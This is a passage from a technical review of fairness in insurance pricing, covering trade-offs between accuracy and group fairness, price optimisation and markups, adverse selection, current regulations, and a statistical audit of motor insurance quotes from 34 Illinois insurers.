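At one end of the front, Boonen and colleagues found a solution with very poor accuracy and near-perfect scores on all three kinds of fairness. They conclude that the network had almost certainly assigned everybody the same price. This happened in both portfolios with boosted trees, but only in the smaller one with GLMs.

Boonen and colleagues attribute the difference to the smoothness of GLM prices, which the network can make fairer through small adjustments. A flat price has a group ratio of exactly 1 and scores of exactly 0 on the other two measures, so another price can dominate it only by matching those scores and being more accurate. Boonen and colleagues say other prices do dominate it in most GLM cases, but more likely the search on the larger portfolio didn't reach the flat price. They also attribute the GLM collapse in the smaller portfolio to its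 size, with the number of generations held equal, but their settings gave that portfolio twice as many generations and more than twice as many candidates.

The collapse occurs because all three fairness scores penalise price differences, whether or not expected claims justify them. Accuracy is the only goal that favours price differences, so if it also counts for little in the selection rule, little prevents the rule from selecting a flat price. If a flat price with an assumed error of €500, far worse than any of the others, is added to the seven in the TOPSIS calculation, its closeness is 0.97 with the published weights, and that of the combined price falls to 0.61. Boonen and colleagues must have rescaled the scores differently or excluded the flat price, because the price they selected is not flat.

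An insurer could avoid the problem by scoring fairness relative to expected claims, for example with the proxy-discrimination measures described earlier. A flat price would still score perfectly on some of these measures, so it would also help to measure accuracy by distance from the best-estimate price. This distance shows the loss of accuracy from a flat price far more clearly than the error against actual claims does.

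### Exact limits when tariff classes must look alike

A genetic search can't prove that no better compromise exists. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich, 2026) instead proves limits that hold for every tariff of a certain kind.

They start from a benchmark price for each customer, such as the best-estimate price. The insurer sorts customers into tariff classes, and everyone in a class pays the same. Two numbers describe the result. The first, L, is the average squared difference between customers' benchmark prices and the average of their class, which is the lowest error that the classes allow. The second, Γ, measures how much the classes differ in group composition:

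Γ = 2 Σ_c s_c · ‖η_c − η‖²

Here s_c is the share of customers in class c, η_c lists the share of each protected group in that class, and η lists each group's share in the whole population. Γ is zero if every class has the same mix of groups.

To price everyone exactly, the insurer needs at least one class for each benchmark price. These classes have a certain value of Γ, written Γ₀, and no tariff with a lower Γ can be fully accurate. If the same population is used for both measures, the loss is at least

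L ≥ (δ²/4) · (Γ₀ − Γ)

where δ is the smallest difference between two benchmark prices.

In the worked portfolio, the benchmark prices are €100, €150, €200 and €250, and each belongs to only one group, so Γ₀ = 1. If the insurer merges them into two classes by mileage, each class is an 80–20 mix and Γ falls to 0.36. The bound is (50²/4) × 0.64 = 400, which equals the excess squared error of the unawareness price, so no other set of classes with the same Γ can have a smaller excess error.

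The bound is less informative at the other extreme. If all classes must have the same mix of groups, the bound on the loss is only 625. But prices for such classes satisfy demographic parity, and the smallest loss that achieves this in this portfolio is 3,625.

Hansen and colleagues also derive what happens when an insurer merges two classes, i and j, with population shares s_i and s_j and average benchmark prices r_i and r_j:

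increase in L = s_i·s_j/(s_i + s_j) · (r_i − r_j)²

decrease in Γ = 2·s_i·s_j/(s_i + s_j) · ‖η_i − η_j‖²

The best classes to merge are therefore those with similar prices but very different group compositions. Choosing a sequence of merges is harder, because each merge changes the options for the next. If classes may contain only neighbouring price levels, dynamic programming can find the exact minimum of L + λΓ for any weight λ. As with the weighted totals above, varying λ may still miss some efficient tariffs.

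### A motor example with three groups

Hansen and colleagues illustrate these results with an invented motor portfolio that has eight benchmark prices from 88 to 116 and three equal-sized protected groups, with average benchmark prices of 98.00, 100.76 and 105.72. They merge neighbouring prices into four, three and two classes and charge each class its average. The last columns show how much each group then pays above or below its benchmark on average.

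| Classes | L | Γ | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.116 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.97 | 0.107 | +0.20 | +0.03 | −0.23 |
| 3 | 8.43 | 0.094 | +0.47 | +0.01 | −0.49 |
| 2 | 19.05 | 0.067 | +1.07 | +0.05 | −1.12 |

With two classes, the typical customer pays about 4.4 above or below their benchmark price. The classes have become more alike, but the cheapest group now subsidises the most expensive one. Someone who favours solidarity may welcome this, while someone who favours actuarial fairness will see a new unfairness created by trying to remove another. The general lower bound for two classes is only about 0.2, far below the actual loss of 19.05, so it is a poor guide to this tariff's loss.

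The insurer can then shift money between classes so that each group pays its benchmark on average, while total income stays the same. This adds 0.23 to L with four classes and 1.47 with three. With two classes, no pair of prices gives all three groups the right average. The most even result leaves groups 1, 2 and 3 paying 0.14 more, 0.21 less and 0.07 more than their benchmarks, with a total error of 26.7. To protect the worst-affected group, an insurer would instead choose prices under which groups 1 and 3 each pay 0.11 more and group 2 pays 0.22 less.

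Γ alone doesn't determine the cost of such corrections. Hansen and colleagues construct a family of tariffs with the same population, benchmark prices and Γ, in which the cost of exact correction grows without limit. A regulator that capped Γ would therefore not know how much it was asking insurers to give up.

Exact correction with four classes also depends on the population used for the fairness test. When Hansen and colleagues change the group shares from one-third each to 50%, 30% and 20%, it becomes impossible without changing total income. The insurer gets closest to equality by overcharging every group by 0.06.

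These theorems are more reliable than a genetic search, but they assume more. The insurer must know each customer's benchmark price and be able to assign customers to classes based on it. In practice, an insurer can only estimate that price from recorded rating factors, and the law may forbid classes that depend on the protected attribute.

### One dial between actuarial pricing and solidarity

The α-fair method of Zhang and colleagues reduces the choice to one number. As the opening section explained, α is the lowest ratio allowed between the prices of two people with the same rating factors. The insurer chooses prices f(x,d) that minimise

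E[(f(X,D) − Y)²]

subject to two conditions for every set of rating factors x:

f(x,d) ≥ α · f(x,d′) for every pair of groups d and d′

Σ_d P(d|x) · [f(x,d) − μ(x,d)] ≥ 0

The second condition is solvency, which means that people with the same rating factors must together pay at least their expected claims, so that no one else subsidizes them.

In the worked portfolio, low-mileage drivers have expected claims of €100 in group a and €150 in group b. The ratio is 0.67, so any α up to 0.67 leaves the best-estimate prices unchanged. With α = 0.8, their prices become about €106 and €132. High-mileage drivers' prices stay the same because their ratio is already 200/250 = 0.8. With α = 1, drivers with the same mileage pay the same unawareness price, which is €110 for low mileage and €240 for high mileage.

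The method therefore doesn't remove the proxy effect even at its strictest setting, α = 1. At any lower setting, the insurer has to know the customer's group to quote a price. Zhang and colleagues present the method as suited to US states with different rules, but where the law bans any use of the attribute, insurers could use it only at α = 1.

They prove that the prices always lie between the lowest and highest expected claims for people with the same rating factors, and that a riskier group never pays less than a safer one. They also give an upper limit on the accuracy lost, which they call typically modest. The limit includes the term

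μ_max² · (R − 1/α)², when R is greater than 1/α

where μ_max is the highest expected claim cost and R is its ratio to the lowest. They suggest that R is often about 10. With α = 0.8, the term is then about 77 times μ_max². Since the prices can never be further than μ_max from expected claims, this limit says nothing useful.

Zhang and colleagues simulated 10,000 health claims in which women cost 120 more than men, and women aged 20 to 40 cost another 200 more. They also used a US health insurance dataset, limited to the range where claims are frequent. Sex was the protected attribute in both datasets. The table gives the mean squared error on test data.

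| Price | Simulated data | Health insurance data |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.01 | 1,659 | 10.41 |
| α = 0.40 | 1,697 | 10.41 |
| α = 0.60 | 3,350 | 10.41 |
| α = 0.80 | 7,039 | 10.70 |
| α = 0.99 | 12,798 | 17.03 |
| Discrimination-free | 13,082 | 18.48 |

In the simulated data, random noise accounts for about 1,600 of each error, so nearly all the increase is a real loss of accuracy. In the health data, the error barely changes until α is above 0.8, presumably because men and women with the same rating factors had fairly similar expected claims. Zhang and colleagues recommend drawing this curve before choosing α. They would accept a high value for the health data but a lower one for the simulated data.

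This advice is sensible for limiting the loss of accuracy, but it allows the largest price differences between men and women where their expected claims differ most. People who object to pricing by sex may object most strongly there. The comparison with the discrimination-free price is also uneven, because that price doesn't use the customer's sex and the α-fair prices do. Near α = 1, where the two kinds of price are most comparable, the errors differ by 2% in the simulated data and 8% in the health data.

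Premiums under the discrimination-free price also fell short of expected claims in both datasets, while those under the α-fair prices slightly exceeded them on average. Lindholm and colleagues already propose correcting an overall shortfall by adjusting the weights on the groups.

### Who should set the weights?

Boonen and colleagues suggest that regulators, insurers and actuaries could express their priorities through the TOPSIS weights, which they describe as a form of participatory governance. Huang and Xin likewise say the right criterion depends on the line of business, the regulatory environment and the goals of the insurer or regulator, but neither proposal gives customers a direct role in the choice.

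Surveys give some idea of what customers would choose. For the RAND study *Public Attitudes Toward Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Sharing in Insurance*, Dixon and Anderson (2024) asked a representative sample of US adults about health, life, motor and flood insurance. Many were willing to pay considerable amounts to subsidise people at higher risk. Respondents accepted a rating factor more readily if people could control it and if it was directly related to the insured risk.

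The answers varied widely with the circumstances. According to Claims Journal (2024), about two-thirds of respondents supported higher premiums for homes at higher risk of flooding, but fewer than 40% did if the owner had a low income and few assets. For health insurance, about 60% supported higher premiums for people who use illegal drugs, but only 6% did for people with certain genetic disorders. BenefitsPRO (2024) reports that the survey had 867 respondents and that fewer than 30% supported linking health premiums to gender, age or race.

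Motor insurance may be different. In the Insurance Research Council's *IRC Survey Finds Support for the Use of Insurance Rating Factors*, 85% of Americans thought it fair to price on previous traffic violations. Respondents generally preferred factors tied to the insured property, such as miles driven, to factors tied to the driver's personal profile. In both surveys, people judged rating factors one by one, and a single weight on "group fairness" can't represent those separate judgements.

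Opinions also differ between groups. Dixon and Anderson found more support for risk-based prices among men, older people, White respondents and people with higher incomes. A weight based on the average answer could therefore override the views of the people fairness rules are meant to protect.

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 US adults about the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Each participant saw one of four scenarios, including a system that sets medical insurance premiums. Some had to choose between options that ranged from strong favouritism with otherwise correct results to no favouritism with highly incorrect results. Preferences depended heavily on the scenario, and many participants did not clearly separate the two goals because they regarded an unfair result as a kind of inaccuracy. The fairness question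 used people with brown hair as the favoured group, which kept it neutral but makes the answers a weak guide to views on favouritism by sex or race.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) traces a set of efficient policies by varying one fairness weight from 0 to 1, so that stakeholders can see how much of one goal they must give up to gain some of the other. A regulator could then set a limit instead of a weight. Hansen and colleagues describe capping some measures and optimising another as a standard way to make such problems practical. A limit has a plain meaning that doesn't depend on how the scores are rescaled.

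Among the seven French prices, the discrimination-free price is the most accurate one with a group ratio of at least 0.8. If the minimum were raised to 0.9, the most accurate qualifying price would be the combined price, whose error is €1.41 higher. If the regulator also banned the use of sex in quotes, none of the seven prices would meet both requirements.

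## Who pays when prices are made fairer

The seven French prices are all predictions of claim cost. Customers also pay a markup, the amount by which the price exceeds expected claims, and insurers set it partly by how readily customers go elsewhere. A cost model that treats men and women equally can therefore still lead to unequal prices. Some customers will also leave because of the new prices, which changes the costs that the others share.

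### From a fair cost estimate to the price charged

An insurer that is free to set its prices looks for the price p that maximises its expected profit from each customer:

expected profit = (p − c) · Q(p)

Here c is the customer's expected claims and Q(p) is the probability that the customer buys at price p. Insurers call this *price optimisation*. It leads to high markups for people who rarely compare offers. The Actuaries Institute's *The price of loyalty* describes how new customers commonly get discounts while long-standing customers with the same risk pay more. Slides from an Actuaries Institute summit (2024) add that many people who shop around less have low incomes or belong to minorities, so price optimisation can discriminate by proxy even if nobody intends it.

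An invented example shows how this affects a fairness rule. A single insurer offers cover to equal numbers of women, with expected claims of €95 each, and men, with expected claims of €130 each. No woman buys above €205 and no man above €210, and each €1 increase in price loses the insurer 1% of either group. The most profitable price for each group is halfway between its expected claims and the price at which nobody in it buys.

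| Rule | Women's price | Men's price | Women's markup | Men's markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €150 | €170 | €55 | €40 |
| One cost estimate for both sexes | €158.75 | €161.25 | €63.75 | €31.25 |
| Equal prices | €160 | €160 | €65 | €30 |
| Equal markups | €142.50 | €177.50 | €47.50 | €47.50 |

In the second row, the insurer has to use the average cost of €112.50 for everyone but can still respond to differences in demand. The price gap shrinks from €20 to €2.50, and the markup gap grows from €15 to €32.50.

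Equal prices widen the markup gap further, to €35, which equals the difference in expected claims. A price is expected claims plus markup, so if two groups pay the same price, their markups must differ by as much as their expected claims do.

Economists measure consumer welfare as the most that buyers would have paid minus what they did pay. In the example, equal prices lower the insurer's profit by 4.3% and average consumer welfare by 2.2%, but women lose 33% of their welfare while men gain 56%.

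### What the market models find

*Welfare implications of fair and accountable insurance pricing* (Huang and Shimao, 2026) estimates such effects from two French motor portfolios, with sex as the protected attribute. Huang's Actuaries Institute slides on an earlier version describe the method for the 100,000 policies that Xin and Huang had used. GLMs and boosted trees predict claims. Claims data do not show who would have declined a higher price, so the customers are simulated, and their behaviour comes from demand models that Einav and colleagues (2010) and Jin and Vasserman (2021) had already estimated. An optimiser then finds the most profitable price that the fairness rule allows for each customer.

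In the simulations, women paid lower prices than men but higher markups. Applying fairness rules to the cost model narrowed the price gap but widened the markup gap. Demographic parity in the final price closed the price gap but left a very large markup gap. The 2026 paper confirms that equalizing prices widens the markup gap.

That finding should hold well beyond the French data, because equal prices must widen the markup gap whenever the group with lower claims starts with a lower price and a higher markup. Whether it starts that way depends on the assumed shape of the demand curve as well as on the groups' shopping habits. Huang (2026), in *When algorithms set your premium*, attributes the higher markup to the lower-risk group being less likely to shop around. In the invented example, though, men and women respond to prices almost identically and women still have the higher markup, because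 with straight-line demand an insurer passes on only half of any difference in costs.

The effects on welfare are less stable. With a single insurer, the slides report these results:

- An "accountability" rule caused large losses for the insurer and its customers. In the 2026 paper, such rules narrow the markup gap but reduce profit.
- Equal prices for men and women had a similar effect, but a smaller one.
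- A ban on price optimisation reduced both profit and consumer welfare.
- A rule of "actuarial group fairness" caused small losses on both sides.

If competition is assumed, the accountability rule and the ban on price optimisation could instead benefit both men and women. Huang and Shimao now conclude that the effect of such a ban depends on the market. Even without competition, the effect may depend on the demand curve. In the invented example, requiring equal markups raises average consumer welfare by 7%, although men are worse off.

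The slides also reported that a 0.5% loss of accuracy could reduce both profit and consumer welfare by 5%. More recent figures support the claim about profit better than the one about consumers. By 2026, Huang put the loss of profit at 3% to over 4% when accuracy fell by less than 1%. She told UNSW BusinessThink that some consumers gain and others lose, even when the average effect looks small.

A small rise in total error can accompany large changes in individual prices, as in the experiments on the same French policies. If a 0.5% rise in RMSE comes entirely from prices moving away from expected claims, the typical price moves by about €46, or more than a third of the average premium. How much profit this costs depends on how strongly customers react, and the data don't include the French drivers' reactions.

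*Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) describes another simulation, in which a regulator adjusts its policy by trial and error. It models health insurance on the assumption that low-risk customers react little to price and high-risk customers react strongly. The paper reports that the learned policy raised social welfare by about 11% over the competitive baseline and improved both fairness and total profit. It attributes the gain to a kind of tacit cooperation among insurers, which is a reason for caution because customers usually pay for the profits that come from weaker competition.

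### Which drivers subsidise which

Boonen and colleagues compare each driver's fair price with that driver's best-estimate price, leaving out competition and customer loyalty. A driver who pays more than the best estimate is subsidising someone else.

In the larger French portfolio, priced with boosted trees, young women pay more than their best-estimate price and young men pay less. Boonen and colleagues say that the unawareness, discrimination-free, barycentre and synthetic-control prices overcorrect, reversing the original difference in risk. Three of these four prices ignore sex, so a woman and a man with the same rating factors pay the same. Under those three, any reversal must come from other differences between young men and young women, such as their cars or where they live.

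The pattern differs in the smaller portfolio, priced with GLMs, where only the residualised price clearly moves money from young women to young men. The other prices mostly make younger drivers subsidise older drivers of the same sex, and the gap between men's and women's average premiums largely remains. Age is not among the rating factors listed for this portfolio, so the shift presumably happens through factors linked to age, such as claims record or job.

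These two comparisons use different types of model as well as different data, so the portfolios may not explain the whole contrast. The best-estimate price is also an estimate, so for a small group such as very young women, some of the apparent subsidy may be an error in that benchmark.

### What a double lift chart can show

A driver who is asked to subsidise others may look for another insurer. Boonen and colleagues use a *double lift chart* to predict who would be tempted. They take the unawareness price as the benchmark and compare a fair price with it:

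1. For each customer, divide the benchmark price by the fair price.
2. Sort customers by this ratio and split them into ten equal bins.
3. Plot the average actual claims in each bin.

The top bins contain the customers for whom the fair price is the better offer. If their claims are high, the fair price may attract higher-risk customers. Boonen and colleagues found that, in both portfolios, fair prices built with GLMs tended to attract lower-risk customers and discourage higher-risk ones, while those built with boosted trees tended to attract higher-risk customers. They conclude that more accurate models may worsen adverse selection.

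The charts don't support so broad a conclusion. Each one compares a fair price with the unawareness price from the same type of model, so none compares a GLM with boosted trees. The charts also don't cover the same fair prices for both model types. They show the discrimination-free price only with GLMs, the synthetic-control price only with boosted trees, and the residualised price with both.

Whether an insurer loses money on a group of drivers depends on the price they pay as well as their claims. In the worked portfolio, suppose one insurer charges the unawareness prices of €110 for low-mileage drivers and €240 for high-mileage drivers, and another charges the discrimination-free prices of €125 and €225. High-mileage drivers go to the second insurer. Their claims average €240, so it loses an average of €15 on each. In the safety-course example, the discrimination-free insurer attracts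 the drivers who took the course. Their claims average €220, the same as everyone else's, but they pay only €190, so the insurer loses an average of €30 on each.

Both examples arise because the unawareness price equals average claims at each set of rating factors, so an insurer that undercuts it for some customers loses money on those it attracts. Low claims in the top bins are therefore not enough to make a fair price profitable, and a chart should show claims alongside the price charged.

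The ratio in these charts measures a customer's incentive to move between two hypothetical insurers, not whether anyone switched. A customer may never request a second quote, or may find a third insurer cheaper than both. If a law requires every insurer to use the fair formula, the benchmark offer no longer exists. To predict the effect on an insurer's portfolio, researchers would need records of the quotes customers received and the ones they accepted.

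Using the larger French portfolio, Xin and Huang found that fair prices led to only limited adverse selection, and that in some scenarios insurers could attract more low-risk customers. One reason may be that the unawareness and discrimination-free prices in that portfolio are so similar that few customers have a reason to switch insurers. Women's average prices under the two differ by only €0.29.

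### Adverse selection with numbers

Adverse selection, in which overcharged customers leave and undercharged ones stay, can feed on itself. Consider optional cover for damage to one's own car:

| Drivers | Expected claims | Most they would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 250 low-risk | €100 | €140 |
| 250 low-risk | €100 | €180 |
| 150 high-risk | €200 | €170 |
| 350 high-risk | €200 | €250 |

If insurers charge each driver their expected claims, all 500 low-risk drivers and 350 of the high-risk drivers buy insurance. The other 150 high-risk drivers cannot afford the €200 premium.

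Suppose a rule requires one price for everyone. A price of €150 would cover average claims if all 1,000 drivers bought insurance, but the first 250 refuse to pay more than €140. Without them, average claims rise to about €167. The remaining 750 drivers will all pay that price, so no one else leaves. But if the second group of low-risk drivers refused to pay more than €160, they would leave too, average claims would rise to €200, and the 150 high-risk drivers with less money would follow. Insurers call this a death spiral, and here it would leave only 350 drivers with cover.

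Even in the milder outcome, the number of insured drivers falls from 850 to 750. But expected claims covered rise from €120,000 to €125,000, because the rule brings in 150 drivers who are likely to need the insurance. *When Is Utilitarian Welfare Higher under Insurance Risk Pooling?* (Chatterjee, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) compares the same two systems by total welfare. Which system is better depends on how many people of each kind leave or join, not on adverse selection alone.

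*Premium Justice*, an article in the University of Chicago Business Law Review, accepts that adverse selection can't justify opposing every such rule, but argues that risk-based prices are fairer because they divide consumer surplus, each buyer's gain from being insured, more equally. In the example, a low-risk driver willing to pay €180 gains €80 under risk-based prices, and a high-risk driver willing to pay €250 gains €50. Under the single price, they gain about €13 and €83. The argument works for these two drivers, but it leaves out the 150 who gain nothing under risk-based prices because they can't afford cover.

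### When the rules really change

Liability cover is compulsory for drivers in most countries, so a low-risk driver can't easily give it up. Adverse selection in motor insurance therefore happens largely between insurers, and it can happen without a fairness rule. In *Competing under Information Heterogeneity*, Cosconati, Xin and colleagues (2026) found that Italian motor insurers differ substantially in how precisely they rate risk. An insurer that rates risk less precisely will tend to undercharge drivers whom its rivals have correctly identified as risky. In her account of a 2026 workshop, Huang reports a home insurance case described by Benjamin Keys of Wharton, in which sophisticated insurers in wildfire zones picked out the safest homes and left their competitors with the worse risks.

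A rule that applies to every insurer prevents rivals from offering low-risk customers a better price, but it also gives insurers a reason to avoid high-risk ones. Irish private health insurance works under *community rating*, in which everyone on the same plan pays the same premium whatever their health. Suppose the premium is €150, and one insurer's customers cost €120 on average while another's cost €180. The first makes €30 per customer and the second loses €30, though neither has set its price badly. A *risk equalisation* scheme transfers money from the first insurer to the second. According to 2013 research on the Irish market cited by Boonen and colleagues, community rating may not deliver fairness across the market if that scheme is weak.

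The European ban on sex-based premiums is harder to evaluate, partly because many insurers do not record their customers' sex. Those insurers cannot calculate how much their male and female customers subsidise each other, or tell whether women have left.

Some US states have banned the use of gender in car insurance at different times, so researchers can compare prices before and after a ban. *Gender-Neutral Pricing and Statistical Discrimination* (Demirci, 2022), a preliminary draft, makes this comparison using insurers' pricing algorithms, which can show whether an insurer gave more weight to proxies for gender after a ban. Measuring adverse selection also requires data on who bought less cover or moved to another insurer. The market models cannot provide this data because they assume how customers will react.

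### Would insurers still pay for accuracy?

The calculations so far hold the insurer's prediction model fixed. *'Un'Fair Machine Learning Algorithms* (Fu, Aseri and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens if a firm chooses how much to spend on accuracy after it knows the fairness rule. It compares laws that forbid the use of demographic information with rules, such as equality of opportunity, that require equal results between groups.

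Suppose a better credit model would cost a lender €800,000 and earn it an extra €1 million a year, so the lender would buy it. Under a rule requiring equal results between groups, the lender may have to give up some of that gain, for example by approving more people whom it expects to default. If the gain falls to €600,000, the lender keeps its old model. It then continues to refuse reliable borrowers whom the better model would have identified, including some from the group the rule was meant to protect.

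Fu and colleagues show that rules that require equal results can make everyone worse off. They also find that investment falls when classification errors are costly, which is when accuracy would otherwise be most valuable.

This result shows what can happen, and it concerns decisions that classify people, not insurance premiums. A motor insurer has a further reason to keep improving its model, because a rival with better predictions can take its most profitable customers. Some of the money spent on better models may do little for society. If two insurers each buy a better model to compete for the same careful drivers, the number of accidents stays the same and customers eventually pay for both models.

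A regulator could also make accuracy depend less on how much each firm spends. Cosconati and colleagues study rules that give competing insurers access to the same information about risk. An insurer that can use shared claims records has less need to develop its own predictors.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, draw a different lesson from the work of Fu and colleagues, which is that regulators need to be confident in the tests that trigger fairness constraints if those constraints can harm the people they are meant to protect. Huang and Hooker would also apply those tests to the final premium, since demand and price optimisation can make the premium unfair even if the cost model is fair.

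## Audits of real prices and the tests regulators use

Auditors need a rule to test final premiums against, and current rules require different kinds of fairness. The EU forbids insurers to price by sex, Colorado and New York have drafted or issued tests of outcomes, and Irish health insurers must charge everyone on a plan the same price. None of these rules requires counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it.

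### What current rules ask for

The EU's ban on pricing insurance by sex is a rule of unawareness. A 2004 directive prohibited sex-based differences in premiums but let member states allow exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged the exception, and in 2011 the European Court of Justice struck it down, effective December 21, 2012. An insurer must now quote the same premium to a man and a woman with the same rating factors.

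Guidelines that the European Commission issued after the judgment still allow insurers to use factors that correlate with sex if those factors affect risk in their own right. The guidelines give engine size in motor insurance as an example. In the worked portfolio, mileage would qualify because it adds €100 to anyone's expected claims. But the guidelines set no numerical test that would detect the further €30 that the unawareness price includes for mileage.

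The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk, along with systems that evaluate creditworthiness. It does not list motor insurance pricing as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but the Act does not specify a fairness criterion or how far a system may deviate from one. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

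Community rating is the strictest of these rules. Everyone in a given plan pays the same price, which satisfies all three kinds of fairness. Average premiums can still differ between groups if one group tends to buy more expensive plans. The US Affordable Care Act applies a looser version to individual health insurance, allowing premiums to vary only with age, tobacco use, location and family size.

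Colorado has the most detailed rules for motor insurers, but it has not yet told them how to test their prices. The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) bars insurers from using external data or models that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, religion, disability and several other characteristics. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended the duties that life insurers already had under this law to motor and health insurers. A motor insurer that uses external data, such as credit scores, home ownership or telematics, must keep an inventory of its models, have its board or a board committee oversee them, and report to the state each July from 2026. The regulation requires insurers to check for unfair discrimination only by race, using tests that the division was to specify later.

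The Colorado Division of Insurance has not specified the tests. In its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the division excused life insurers from describing their tests in their 2024 and 2025 reports, but expected a description from 2026 onwards. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the division reissued the bulletin on June 10, 2026 with an open-ended waiver that also covers motor and health insurers.

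What a test might look like is clear from a draft for life insurance that the division released in September 2023. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, describe the procedure:

1. The insurer infers each applicant's race from their name and address.
2. It runs a regression of approvals and premiums on inferred race, with controls for policy type, sum insured, age, gender and tobacco use.
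3. If a racial gap is statistically significant and larger than 5 percentage points in approvals or 5% of the average premium, the insurer tests individual variables to find the source.

An audit's result depends heavily on the controls. In the worked portfolio, the unawareness price leaves a gap of €78 between the groups, or 45% of the average premium, but the gap is zero if the regulator accepts mileage as a control.

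The American Council of Life Insurers proposed its own draft in June 2024, which allowed more freedom in the choice of controls. Its regression would also control for the output of the insurer's model. If an insurer charges exactly what its model predicts, this test would find no disparity, however unequal the predictions are.

New York gives insurers more discretion over how they test their prices. In July 2024 its Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, which encourages insurers to assess whether their prices have disproportionate adverse effects on protected groups or on similarly situated customers, but does not prescribe a method or expect them to collect more data on protected attributes. An earlier draft listed several measures, including ratios and differences in average outcomes, but as Huang and Hooker point out, it did not specify whether insurers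 should first adjust for legitimate risk factors.

| Rule | Closest criterion | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on pricing by sex | Unawareness | Proxy effects of permitted factors |
| Community rating | Flat price within a plan | Which plans each group buys |
| Colorado draft, test of racial gaps | Conditional demographic parity, for averages | Whether similar tests will apply to motor insurance |
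| Colorado draft, test of variables | No proxy discrimination | How large an effect matters |
| New York circular letter | Demographic parity, conditional or not | The measure, controls and tolerance |
| EU AI Act | None named | The criterion and the tolerance |

More states may follow. Connecticut has proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and its plan would also require insurers to have a way to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, December 4, 2026).

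### An audit of 34 Illinois insurers

Huang and Hooker's May 2026 audit shows how tests like Colorado's would work on motor premiums. It uses quotes that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2017, covering 34 insurers and 923 zip codes. The quotes differ only by insurer and zip code. Each is for liability cover for the same driver, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry.

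The protected attribute is defined at the zip code level. In 104 of the 923 zip codes, at least half the residents are not white. The average quote in those zip codes was $482 a year, about 35% more than the $356 average elsewhere. The state's figures for average claims per insured vehicle were only about 12% higher there.

For each insurer, Huang and Hooker fitted the model

ln(premium) = constant + β · minority + γ · ln(state risk) + ψ · Chicago + remainder

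Here "minority" equals 1 in the 104 zip codes and 0 elsewhere, "state risk" is the state's claims figure, and "Chicago" marks zip codes in the city. Since the model is logarithmic, e^β is the ratio of premiums in minority and other zip codes with the same state risk and the same Chicago status. The ratios range from 1.09 to 1.43. Applied to the average premium of $370, they correspond to gaps of $34 to $158 a year. (Huang and Hooker use the same $370 for all 34 insurers, so a cheap insurer's actual gap in dollars is smaller than the published one.)

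An ordinary significance test checks whether a gap differs from zero. An insurer with a trivial gap will fail if there is enough data, and one with a large gap can pass if there is too little. Huang and Hooker instead use *equivalence testing*, in which an insurer passes only if the whole confidence interval for its gap lies within a stated tolerance. The insurer fails if the whole interval lies outside the tolerance, and the auditor needs more data if the interval crosses the limit. This puts the burden of proof on the insurer, which seems reasonable because the insurer controls the pricing formula.

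All 34 insurers fail the test, which requires them to meet two tolerances at once. One is the 5% from Colorado's draft, which is $18.51 here. The other comes from US employment law, where a selection rate for one group below 0.80 times another's can be evidence of discrimination. Applied to prices, this rule allows ratios between 0.80 and 1.25.

| Insurer | Ratio | Gap at $370 | 0.80 rule alone | 5% rule alone |
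|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Property & Casualty | 1.427 | $158 | Fail | Fail |
| State Farm Mutual | 1.248 | $92 | Undecided | Fail |
| USAA Casualty | 1.095 | $35 | Pass | Fail |
| Garrison Property & Casualty | 1.091 | $34 | Pass | Fail |

USAA Casualty's ratio of 1.095 is well inside the 0.80 rule but almost twice what the 5% rule allows. The published intervals give these totals for the whole market:

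| Largest price difference allowed | Pass | Undecided | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| 10% | 0 | 3 | 31 |
| 25% (the 0.80 rule) | 17 | 8 | 9 |

The conclusion that every insurer fails depends on the 5% rule. Huang and Hooker write that none of the intervals comes near the limit of the 0.80 rule, but eight of them contain that limit. The intervals are labelled 90%, but they extend 1.28 standard errors on either side, which makes them 80% intervals. Recalculating them as 90% intervals leaves the totals in the table unchanged.

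A rule written for hiring may be too loose for prices, since few people would call a 24% surcharge on the same driver negligible. But neither tolerance is based on a study of what the gaps cost customers. Huang and Hooker list such a study as future work.

The 34 verdicts are also not independent evidence, because many of the companies belong to the same groups and seem to share pricing formulas. For example, the two State Farm companies have the same ratio to three decimal places.

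### Why the usual standard error is wrong

A regression normally treats the variation it cannot explain as random noise. That makes sense for claims, because the same driver may crash one year and not the next. But a pricing formula is deterministic, so an auditor who submits the same profile twice gets the same quote. The unexplained variation in a regression of quotes therefore comes from parts of the formula that the auditor's model omits or simplifies, such as territory factors.

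The only uncertainty comes from the choice of profiles, because another sample of zip codes would have given a somewhat different β. An auditor with quotes for every zip code in the market would have no sampling error, and the gap would be a property of the formula.

The usual standard error assumes that the unexplained part is equally variable everywhere. The corrected one uses the size of each remainder where it occurs. With x for a zip code's values in the model, X for all of these together and r for the remainders, the two variance formulas are

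usual: s² (XᵀX)⁻¹

corrected: (XᵀX)⁻¹ (Σ rᵢ² xᵢxᵢᵀ) (XᵀX)⁻¹

where s² is the average squared remainder. (Huang and Hooker use a refinement that also enlarges the remainders of unusual zip codes.) Statisticians have long used the corrected formula for noisy data whose spread varies. Huang and Hooker's point is that auditors of fixed formulas should use it by default.

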